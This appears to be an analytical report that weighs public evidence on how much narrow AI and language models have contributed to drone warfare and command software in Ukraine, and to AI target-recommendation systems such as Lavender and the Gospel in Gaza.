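Armies can also beat jamming without AI. Steckler reports that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a thin fiber-optic cable back to the pilot. Commands and video travel through the cable as light, so radio noise does not affect them and hills or buildings do not block them. However, the cable's length limits the drone's range, and the cable adds weight and can snag or break.

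Drones controlled by cable also get through jamming, so the success of terminal guidance against jamming is weaker evidence that the army needed AI. But cable does not help an unskilled pilot, who must still fly the drone into the target by hand.

Bondar's figures combine the effects of a secure link and better steering by software. An experiment could separate them by having similar crews attack similar targets with ordinary radio drones, fiber-optic drones and software-guided radio drones. The gap in results between the first two would show the value of a secure link, and any further gap between the fiber-optic and guided drones would show what the software adds through better steering.

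### How many drones carry AI guidance

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Bondar cautioned that the real number of drones with AI guidance might be much higher. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting reached FPV drones on a large scale in 2025. By 2026 CSIS was calling target recognition and navigation aids routine in Ukraine, and dozens of Ukrainian units were flying The Fourth Law's guided drone. There appears to be no reliable public count of AI-guided drones for 2026.

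AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a Reuters report from June, described drones as "still mostly flown by pilots". Two months later, Steckler wrote that many FPV drones now include some AI but that most are only as effective as the person flying them. Both descriptions are consistent with wide use of terminal guidance, because a pilot flies a guided drone for all but the last few hundred meters.

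The share of strikes made by drones is far better known than the share made by AI-guided drones, and the two are easily confused. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defense minister until the summer of 2026, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at over 95 percent (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In June he had put it at over 90 percent, and reported more than 800,000 verified targets since January (Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони стали головною зброєю*, "Drones have become the main weapon"). CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Fedorov championed the drone program and had reason to stress its success, but by all three figures drones make most strikes.

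All of them count every drone, including those a person steers until impact. AI's share of the hits depends on how many attack drones have guidance, and that count is missing. Suppose a guided drone is five times as likely to hit as an unguided one. If 0.5 percent of attack drones have guidance, they account for about 2.5 percent of all drone hits. If 10 percent have it, they account for 36 percent, and if half have it, 83 percent. Fedorov's 95 percent is compatible with any of these shares, so it is strong evidence that drones give a military advantage but almost no evidence that AI does.

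### Supply lines and interceptors

In the spring of 2026, fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began to hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe makes the boldest claim for an effect on the whole campaign, that these weapons may prove decisive, and shows a Hornet drone about to strike a Russian van. Swift Beat, a company backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet. Terminal guidance should help more at such distances than at the front, because radio links are harder to maintain and a moving truck has no fixed coordinates to program in advance.

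Satellite links are another possible explanation. According to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026* (2026), Ukraine used drones equipped with Starlink, the satellite internet service, in its campaign against Russian logistics. Starlink lets a person watch and steer a drone far beyond the range of a pilot's radio. Ukraine also makes tens of thousands of these medium-range drones a year, and larger numbers alone would mean more trucks hit. Separating these causes would require hit rates for drones with a satellite link but no AI, and for drones with AI but no satellite link.

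Hitting convoys also does not ensure that Russian units run out of fuel and ammunition, which is the aim. Armies adapt to such attacks, as North Vietnam did. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relays a Ukrainian officer's view that light medium-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kilograms can no longer disrupt logistics on either side, and that drones with warheads of 20 kilograms or more now do much of that work. If he is right, drones need a large enough warhead as well as guidance software to disrupt logistics.

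Interceptors, which destroy other drones in the air, are another promising use of machine vision. A drone against an empty sky is easier to detect than a camouflaged truck in a wood, and the two aircraft close too fast for a pilot to steer by delayed video. In April 2026, Ukrainian soldiers trained with the AS3 interceptor from Merops, an American system that Reuters describes as AI-powered. Steckler reports that interceptors and attack drones from Schmidt's companies have flown thousands of missions. That total combines defense and attack and includes no success rate, so it shows extensive use but not how large the benefit is.

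### Drones that select their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Russia appears to have used such a weapon in an attack that killed a student and two men near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Kramer (2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian investigators in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published in the New York Times on August 24.

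The weapon was a Molniya, a small drone that resembles a model airplane. According to investigators, its operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where its software would pick the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the article, adds that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers but no antennas.

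A drone without an antenna cannot be flown by radio, but it could be following programmed coordinates. The investigators also found stored terrain images, which show that the drone could navigate by sight. Only the code, which they said listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, suggests that it could select targets. They could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted it. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that two recovered drones contained its computer, but the account of what the code contained comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicizing Russian attacks of this kind. Bondar, who was not one of the investigators, called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI.

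The attack is weak evidence of military advantage, because the drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station and the people it killed were civilians. Such weapons would be valuable because they need no pilots, who have become prime targets, and have no link that jamming could cut.

Ukraine may have been the first to use autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report, which surfaced in June 2026, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea.

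How close Russia is to full autonomy depends on the definition. CSIS judges that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Yet the same paper calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and warns that Russia is already fielding such systems. Bondar and Mande define end-to-end autonomy as a drone receiving only a goal, then planning its route, finding the target and deciding how to strike it. The Zaporizhzhia drone falls short of that because people chose the gas station, but it would meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them plausible within a few years.

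Marina Miron of King's College London argues that AI on board a drone matters less than software, such as Ukraine's Delta, that passes the drone's footage to the nearest artillery unit (*Attacks will be fully autonomous*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

Russia has extended autonomous guidance to larger weapons. Kryzhanivska reports that it struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on December 2, 2026. Russia began developing the technology in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites. Some designs can also find, select and strike a target without an operator. They run on ordinary single-board computers, such as the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100.

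The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, whom Kryzhanivska cites, counted roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones launched at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. His count covers jet-powered drones in general, not a particular model such as the Geran-4. Attack drones normally do better at night, when they are harder to see, but cameras work better by day. Luzghin infers that Russia is using the city as a test range, to calibrate its optical guidance and to learn from residents' videos what the drones hit. This is one analyst's reading, and Russia would also have reason to attack by day to frighten the population. If he is right, Russia's engineers do not yet trust the guidance enough to stop testing it.

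## Command software and language models in the Ukraine war

Commanders have to choose among thousands of targets, and Ukraine's forces do much of this with Delta, software that puts reports from the whole front on one digital map. Miron may be right that Delta matters more than the AI on board a drone, but that doesn't tell us how much of Delta's value comes from AI.

### Delta and its video analysis

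Volunteers started Delta in 2016 as a map for soldiers in the Donbas, and the Ministry of Defense took it over in 2023. NATO Allied Command Transformation says it has more than 200,000 users. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, Delta takes in data from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and scouts. A commander sees enemy positions in layers and can filter them, for instance to show only electronic warfare stations. Each object has a label, a picture and details of its source, so the commander can contact whoever reported it. Another module schedules about 106,000 drone missions a month so that crews do not jam each other. A third, described in The Insider's *General AI*, divides targets among neighboring units.

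The Vezha module carries live video from hundreds of drones, and a computer vision system called Avengers searches the video and marks enemy vehicles. *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, gives the system's count in September 2024 as 12,000 a week, or about 52,000 a month. Around the same time, CSIS reported that military personnel were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta each month. The two counts cover different things, and either may include the same tank several times, but people were clearly still adding most of the objects on the map.

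By August 2026 the ministry was crediting its detection system with finding 70 percent of targets in more than 100,000 video streams a month, Janes reported. The ministry says in *Smart weapons* that one detection takes 2.2 seconds. It does not say how often the system raises false alarms, which waste analysts' time and, if nobody catches them, ammunition.

The ministry also says AI cuts the time analysts spend searching images and video by up to 90 percent. Ukraine's defense-technology cluster, Brave1, had earlier given the same figure for Clarity, a program that scans drone pictures on an ordinary laptop (Litnarovych, in *Meet Clarity*). The figure may therefore be the best case for one product rather than an average across the army.

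### Faster strikes without AI

Delta cut the time needed to pass on strike data after detecting a target from as much as 72 hours to minutes, a Ukrainian deputy defense minister said in Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*. He has an interest in praising his ministry's software, but a large gain is plausible because Delta's shared map replaces a chain of calls and messages.

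Little of that gain requires AI. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, the volunteers who built such systems before 2022 used modern data software but no machine learning. One of these systems, Kropyva, sends the nearest available battery a target's coordinates and the calculated aiming data. It routinely cuts the time from order to strike by a factor of up to ten, and 90 to 95 percent of Ukrainian artillery units use it.

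Delta's strike totals do not isolate AI's contribution either. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) reports that Delta verified more than 130,000 destroyed or damaged targets, roughly 2,100 a day, in the two months after the whole army adopted it in August 2025. A quarter of them were soldiers. The army would have hit many of these targets without Avengers.

### What Palantir supplies

Palantir's chief executive visited Kyiv in June 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Insider describes several Palantir products, most of which do work that needs no language model:

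- MetaConstellation combines data from different satellites. Ukraine's military uses it for reconnaissance and targeting.
- Gotham looks for links between satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. Fedorov has not confirmed that Ukrainian forces use it, though he has said that Palantir systems help to plan strikes deep inside Russia.
- Foundry does similar work for civilian agencies. Ukraine's Economy Ministry uses it to decide which areas to clear of mines first.

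The exception is Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which lets an operator type a question and receive proposed courses of action. The Insider describes AIP in general terms and does not report that Ukraine's army has used it.

Ukrainian military intelligence plans long-range drone raids with a platform called PRISMA. It compares earlier flights with Russian radar coverage and interception points, then calculates thousands of routes at a time through the gaps. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA is built on Gotham, but that is weak evidence. Whoever built it, calculating routes is a task for optimization software rather than a chatbot.

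### Ukrainian uses of language models

Ukraine used AI to process Russian speech early in the war. Wagstaff (2023) writes in *New Model Army* that Ukraine developed voice recognition and translation software to exploit unencrypted Russian radio, but he names no model. In 2022 the American company Primer adapted its own models into purpose-built ones that cleaned up intercepted audio, transcribed and translated it, and highlighted important statements. Its engineers had to retrain some of them on Russian slang for weapons and vehicles (Primer's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter*).

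Such tools had not replaced human listeners by February 2024. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *Detecting Russian ‘carrots’ and ‘tea bags’* (2024) described a 50-person Ukrainian unit whose soldiers listened through headphones and checked what they heard against drone images.

Lysk, a European start-up, is retraining OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe combat radio, according to SLDinfo's *From Noise to Knowledge* (2026). Although Whisper is an open-weight model from a frontier laboratory, it counts as narrow AI because it only handles speech. It is unclear whether Ukrainian units use Lysk's version, and there appears to be no public measure of what automatic transcription has added to Ukrainian intelligence.

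Other tools sort written reports. Griselda, a Ukrainian system that feeds into Delta, collects messages from social media, drones, satellites and hacked databases. Fedorov said information passes through it in 28 seconds (Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence*), but one of the developers told ITC.ua (2024) that a human operator decides whether each report is credible. The training organization Boryviter has a language model that filters social media posts about Russian troops, but its analysts still do the analysis (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine develops AI to track Russian troops through social media*).

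The best-measured language tool in Ukrainian service is an assistant that answers questions about how to use Delta, such as how to draw a route, from the software's documentation. It is now available to all Delta users. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* that the assistant handles about a quarter of queries sent through the web interface. Requests to support staff through that channel fell by about 27 percent, and the wait for a response became 30 times shorter. The ministry does not name the model.

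Waits could fall this much if the staff had been nearly overwhelmed. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is proportional to *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time the staff are busy. If they were busy 98.7 percent of the time, cutting the workload by 27 percent would lower that share to 72 percent and shorten the average wait about thirtyfold. Alternatively, the ministry may have compared the assistant's instant replies with waits in the old queue. In either case, the assistant helps soldiers learn the software faster but does not locate the enemy for them.

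Marichka is more ambitious. Ukraine's Central Research Institute of the Armed Forces presented it in July 2026 as a closed military system similar to ChatGPT. It is meant to gather information, calculate the balance of forces, and propose and simulate options for the commander. The institute's head said that headquarters at brigade level and above take 6 to 12 hours to reach a decision, and that Marichka could cut this to minutes. This is a forecast, since hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026) also reports that the system is a pilot project, built from open sources and tested on training data. The institute has not said which model it uses.

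Some planning software may be further along. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's Defense AI Center, told Reuters in June that AI already helps plan combat operations (Kiprinform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage* (2026)). That could equally mean a language model or route planning like PRISMA's.

Ukraine uses a frontier model in civilian government. Diia.AI, an assistant for public services, runs on Google's Gemini, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *AI agents, WIN-WIN partnerships and a homegrown LLM*. The government is also developing a national language model with the telecom company Kyivstar, partly for defense. Tsvok oversaw the launch of both projects before he moved to the Defense AI Center, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the reason Delta doesn't use frontier models.

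Secrecy is a more likely obstacle to using Gemini at a headquarters than a lack of internet connections, since staff would have to send their plans to a foreign company's model. Delta already stores its data on cloud servers abroad, which soldiers reach through Starlink, and a headquarters could reach Gemini in the same way.

Ukrainian programmers probably use coding assistants, as programmers elsewhere do. This could be the largest contribution of frontier models to the war, but the assistants' use would be hard to detect in the finished software.

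### Russian command software and language models

Russia has followed a similar order. Bondar's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (CSIS) describes Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs that became widespread by August 2025. The drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to Groza, which calculates the range and angle from stored firing tables. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. The programs cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes, and no step requires a trained model.

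Russian military scholars judged in early 2025 that their country was 1.5 to 2 years behind Ukraine in such software. Russia's defense ministry has since announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical units a shared picture of the battlefield. Bondar cannot tell whether it is new or a reworked version of an earlier system that failed in the field.

The Russian military rates its AI on a nine-step scale of technological readiness, where 1 is basic research and 9 is proven use. It puts computer vision and signal analysis at 6 to 9 and text processing at only 1 to 3. These are self-assessments from military literature, but the low score for text is more credible because it is unflattering.

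Bondar's account of Russian language models is not entirely consistent. In her summary, she writes that Russian developers are actively adapting Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA for military use. Later in the paper, she calls such adaptation likely and reports that no certified text-analysis tool is in operational use. Both accounts can be true if civilian volunteers are experimenting with models that the army has not approved. The summary also lists YOLO, which is a family of object detectors, not a language model.

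Her April 2026 CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, is firmer, finding that Russia does not compete in frontier AI and instead builds government and military applications on the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. Because these models are open-weight, Russia depends on foreign laboratories to develop them but not to run them. There appears to be no published measure of what the applications have achieved in the field. Anthropic has reported that Russian operators gave espionage and weapons work to AI agents, which suggests that some Russians also use frontier models.

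Generative AI has a longer record in Russian propaganda. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the Doppelgänger campaign used it to mass-produce text and images for fake copies of Western and Ukrainian news sites. More recently, a Russian military blogger credited one brigade with seizing seven settlements more than 10 kilometers ahead of the actual front. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* links the claims to videos that the institute suspects were altered with AI. Such videos may mislead the public, and could also mislead Russian commanders about where their own troops are.

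### Combat data as training material

Tsvok expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data and interprets it better (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*). The data Ukraine shares mostly improve narrow models. Its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labeled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets, most of them from Delta. Companies train their own models on the frames without direct access to sensitive information. Vetted firms from partner countries can also apply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames*.

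A second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, which Ukraine created with Palantir, specializes in aerial targets. By May 2026, more than 100 companies were using it to train over 80 models. The Insider reports that Ukraine raised its interception rate for Shahed attack drones from 83 to 91 percent in six months, which means the share getting through fell by almost half. Better detection models may have helped, but so may more interceptors, better radar coverage or more experienced crews.

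A detector needs labeled frames. These could also help retrain a vision-language model, but they would do little for a model that drafts plans. Such a model would learn more from orders, intelligence reports and records of past decisions, which are harder to share because they reveal how an army makes decisions. Ukraine is cautious even with a close ally. Germany is set to adopt Delta but will not get access to its combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*). The French company Mistral, which makes general-purpose models, is seeking access to that data, according to the Intelligence Online report *Mistral AI pursuing Palantir-style partnership with Kyiv* (2026).

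Russia is building a similar collection. Since 2025 its military has gathered drone video, flight data and strike results, and tied each recording to the pilot's personal number so that nobody can inflate the results. This data, too, is mainly for vision models and for training pilots.

### Two kinds of AI on the same front

Both armies put vision models into wide use while their language models were still sorting messages, answering help-desk questions or in trials. The armies had different suppliers and constraints, so it is less likely that vision models came first through an accident of procurement. Drone video is plentiful, a detector runs on cheap hardware, and a crew can see within minutes whether the detector was right. For finding and hitting targets in this war, the public evidence clearly favors narrow AI, although much of the gain in speed came from maps, data links and firing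 tables.

Language models have the most room to help with planning, but the evidence there is much weaker because neither side is publicly known to have put a frontier model into its command system. Bondar cites a Russian analysis that found drafting, presenting and approving documents takes more than 55 percent of the time spent on planning and carrying out a mission. If Ukrainian staffs work similarly, a model that did all their paperwork instantly would cut a six-hour decision to about 2.7 hours. Deciding in minutes, as Marichka's developers promise, would also require commanders to coordinate and decide much faster than they do now.

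## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

The Israeli army used narrow AI in Gaza to suggest which buildings and people to attack. This is an earlier step in the targeting cycle than in Ukraine, where narrow AI mostly helped soldiers spot targets in video and hit them. Journalists have described three Israeli systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggested buildings, Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and "Where's Daddy?" signaled when a marked person came home.

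Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from Israeli intelligence officers, most of them anonymous, who spoke to journalists, and from the army, which denies much of what they said. Neither has released records that would show which account is correct. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* notes that the group sent the army detailed questions in May 2024 and got no reply.

### The Gospel

The Israeli army (IDF, 2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that combines data from separate databases and points analysts to physical objects that may be linked to an armed group. For example, an informant's report, an intercepted call and a satellite image might all concern the same warehouse. An analyst searching three databases could miss the connection, while software that links records by location can put the warehouse near the top of a list. The army first used the Gospel in an operation in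 2021.

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation with the news site Local Call, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel also recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A former officer said a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Another source, who worked in the army's target division, said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

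The best-known figure for the system's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the army until early 2023. He said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that "the machine" produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The true gain was probably large but far below the 730-fold difference between those rates. The army struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014, which would have taken more than a century to find at 50 a year, so Kochavi must have been comparing an unusually slow year with the peak of a war. He also had reason to praise a division that the army set up while he led it.

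### How Lavender scores a person

Lavender dates from 2020, according to Washington Post findings relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Its scores were among the estimates that fed into the Gospel. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender learned the characteristics of known members and then scored other people from 1 to 100.

The army has not published the model, but the general method is well understood. Developers start with files on people they believe to be members and turn each file into a list of features. The Jerusalem Post names three features that could raise a person's score: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files. An intelligence officer told the Associated Press that family ties and intercepted calls also counted. A training algorithm then finds the feature weights that best separate the presumed members from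 everyone else. A feature common among the presumed members and rare in the rest of the population gets a large weight.

The developers cannot be sure who the non-members are, since some people outside the known group are unidentified members. The features can also change meaning. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people in Gaza, so a new address no longer distinguished militants from their neighbors. Unless someone retrained the model or dropped that feature, the model would have raised the scores of ordinary families who had fled.

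To turn scores into a list of names, someone has to set a cut-off. In the invented example below, the army scores 100,000 people, of whom 3,000 are members.

| Cut-off | Members marked | Non-members marked | Share of list that is wrong | Members missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,500 | 75 | 5% | 1,500 |
| 80 | 2,400 | 267 | 10% | 600 |
| 60 | 2,850 | 1,900 | 40% | 150 |

Lowering the cut-off finds more members but adds non-members faster. Moving it from 80 to 60 adds 2,083 names, of which 78 percent are non-members. An error rate measured at one cut-off therefore does not hold at a lower one, and a commander who demands more names from the same data will get a less accurate list.

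All the available evidence indicates that Lavender is narrow AI. Its developers trained it to estimate one thing, and it cannot summarize a report or plan a strike. It predates ChatGPT by two years, and building it does not require a frontier laboratory. The army calls Lavender a "general-purpose database", but it means a store of information that analysts can use in various ways.

### The error rate and 37,000 names

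Lavender marked 37,000 people as potential targets at its peak, according to an officer quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which reports interviews by the Guardian. +972 Magazine reports that the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's results were wrong. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not members of an armed group. The Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, likewise concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

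A "10 percent error rate" could also mean that the system wrongly marks 10 percent of all non-members. If the army scored a million people, including 30,000 members, the system would then wrongly mark 97,000 people, more than twice the number on the reported list. The first meaning, that 10 percent of the names on the list are wrong, is therefore much more likely. Because non-members vastly outnumber members, the system could correctly clear 99.6 percent of the 970,000 non-members and still wrongly mark 3,700 of them, or one in ten of the names on the list.

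The 10 percent error rate may be too low. It implies that 33,300 names were correct, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, whose members could make up the difference, but only if the system identified almost every Hamas member. If it didn't, then Hamas was larger than Israel thought, the army counted people with looser ties as members, or more than 10 percent of the names were wrong. These figures are too rough to show which explanation is right.

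It is unknown how many of the 3,700 were attacked. +972 Magazine reports that the army bombed many of the people on the list, usually at home with their families. The error rate covers only the people Lavender marked, so it excludes relatives and neighbors killed in strikes on people Lavender had identified correctly.

RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds no sign that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without one, the same kinds of mistake would recur.

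### Twenty-second checks and the army's reply

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the person was male, according to a passage of the Lavender investigation reproduced by Longreads (2024). Such a check would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but not men. Another officer told the Guardian that he had "zero added-value as a human" except as a stamp of approval.

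The IDF calls the claim that its systems select targets autonomously "completely false". In an account last updated in October 2026, it says that Lavender and the Gospel only help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and that Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack. Under the procedures it describes, an analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander then decides whether to strike. The procedures also require a separate estimate of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each strike.

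Much of this disagreement arises because the army mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. A person could have approved every target, as the army maintains, and still have added almost nothing. But the two accounts cannot both be right about the quality of the checks, because the army's rules call for a thorough examination and 20 seconds is not enough for one.

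The officers' account is more convincing on this point, because several of them independently described superficial checks and some admitted their own part in them. But they are a small group and may not represent the whole army. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told the Associated Press that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. With 20 people and one day per strike, 37,000 strikes would take 740,000 person-days. The two figures cover different steps, so their ratio does not measure what AI contributed. But they suggest that much of the speed came from cutting human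 review, which an army can do without AI.

Human review could catch serious mistakes. An officer told the Associated Press about a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed at least 1,000 high school students taking an exam. The system had flagged the students as potential militants, and the spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in their files. The officer noticed the error before anyone acted on it.

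### "Where's Daddy?"

According to the Lavender investigation, the third system tracked people whom Lavender had marked and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The army then often struck the homes with unguided bombs.

This tool may not have needed machine learning. If the army knows where a person lives and where their phone is, a simple rule can send an alert when the two locations match. The alert can still be wrong if someone else is carrying the phone or the location is imprecise, and the person may leave before the bomb arrives. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army sometimes saved time by striking based on a phone location that covered a wide area, killing civilians, when a little more work would have narrowed it down.

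"Where's Daddy?" increased the number of people the army could find, because it is easier to locate a man at home than in a tunnel or on the move. It also made it likely that his family would be with him during a strike. On October 10, 2023, an airstrike on an apartment building in Gaza City killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. No public evidence shows that the tool was used in that strike, but a system that signals arrivals would also have to signal departures to prevent strikes on homes while the target is out.

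### Microsoft and OpenAI services

The Israeli army also bought general-purpose AI. In February 2025 the Associated Press, citing internal company data, reported that the army's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than just before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. The data the army stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to 13.6 petabytes, and its use of Microsoft's computers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

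The 200-fold rise does not measure how much the army depended on these services. The starting level is not public, and it was probably low, because commercial language models were new in 2023. The figure also combines narrow AI with general-purpose models. The army heavily used transcription and translation tools, which are narrow by the test used here, and OpenAI models that are not identified in the data, but heavy use is not evidence of a benefit.

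The Associated Press reported that the Israeli army used Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, to transcribe, translate and store phone calls, texts and voice messages from mass surveillance. An intelligence officer said he used Azure to search a 50-page document for conversations between two people, or for passages in which people gave each other directions. He could then compare the results with the army's own targeting systems to pinpoint a location. Here, commercial AI prepared material for use alongside the Israeli systems that helped choose targets.

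Errors could pass from one system to the next. The Arabic word for the grip of a rocket-propelled grenade launcher also means "payment". In one case the machine translation used the wrong meaning, and the person checking it did not notice at first. People discussing payments could have ended up on target lists if another officer had not happened to be there. The army requires an Arabic speaker to review any translated call that it uses to identify a target, but this case shows the review can fail. The officer said he had also seen actual targeting mistakes caused by wrong translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but he did not say how many.

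No published figure shows how much these services added to Israeli operations. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the army's senior information technology officer, said that AI had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The logos of Microsoft, Google and Amazon were on the screen behind her, but she did not separate the effect of cloud storage from that of AI, or the effect of American models from that of Israeli ones.

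### Unit 8200's own language model

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the army formed a team to study the technology. Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that was training a language model on intercepted Arabic, first tried to use OpenAI's model. According to +972 Magazine, OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access or let it install the model on the unit's closed network. The army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure.

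Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, used in newspapers and official documents, and not the dialects Palestinians speak. The unit therefore needed recordings of everyday conversations. A call in which someone says he is waiting outside a school has no intelligence value, but it is useful for training the model on how people talk. After October 2023, reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs joined the project.

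Ori Goshen, a founder of AI21 Labs, said an officer could ask such a model whether two people had ever met, while older software could only search for words. He also warned that the answers often make no sense. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and there is no public evidence that it has influenced an operation.

Smaller language models were already in use in the West Bank. They transcribed and translated calls, sorted messages, and picked out people who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the results without waiting for Unit 8200's translators. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the models had significantly increased the number of arrests, but gave no figures. More arrests would make Israelis safer only if the people arrested were dangerous, and one source said a commander sometimes simply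 wanted 100 arrests a month.

### Microsoft withdraws some services

Microsoft at first defended its work for the Israeli military, announcing in May 2025 that an internal and an external review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on other companies' clouds, so the reviews could not rule out such use.

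That August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. On September 25, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records because the company did not open the military's files. It therefore shows what the unit used but cannot show whether a recording led to a strike.

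Nobody has published a comparison of the unit's work before and after the withdrawal, so it is unclear how much the unit needed American AI. If its work had become slower or less accurate and it had found no substitute, that would be good evidence that the services mattered. A drop in strikes would not be, because a ceasefire began in Gaza about two weeks later and strikes would have fallen anyway. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the Israeli defense ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competing cloud, which suggests that the storage, at least, was replaceable. Microsoft continues to supply the ministry with other services, including translation.

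### More targets and looser rules

The Israeli air force hit targets in Gaza much faster in 2023 than in earlier wars. The table uses totals collected by +972 Magazine.

| War | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day | Gospel in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 | No |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 | No |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 | No |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 | Yes |
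| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 | Yes |

The 2021 war suggests that the Gospel alone does not explain the increase. The rate that year was lower than in 2008–2009 and 2012, although Israeli officials called 2021 their "First AI War" and said that AI had let them carry out far more airstrikes. Intelligence sources said that after ten days of fighting in 2021, the air force had no targets of military value left. The comparison is imperfect, because the Gospel may have improved between 2021 and 2023 and the army may not have counted targets the same way in every war.

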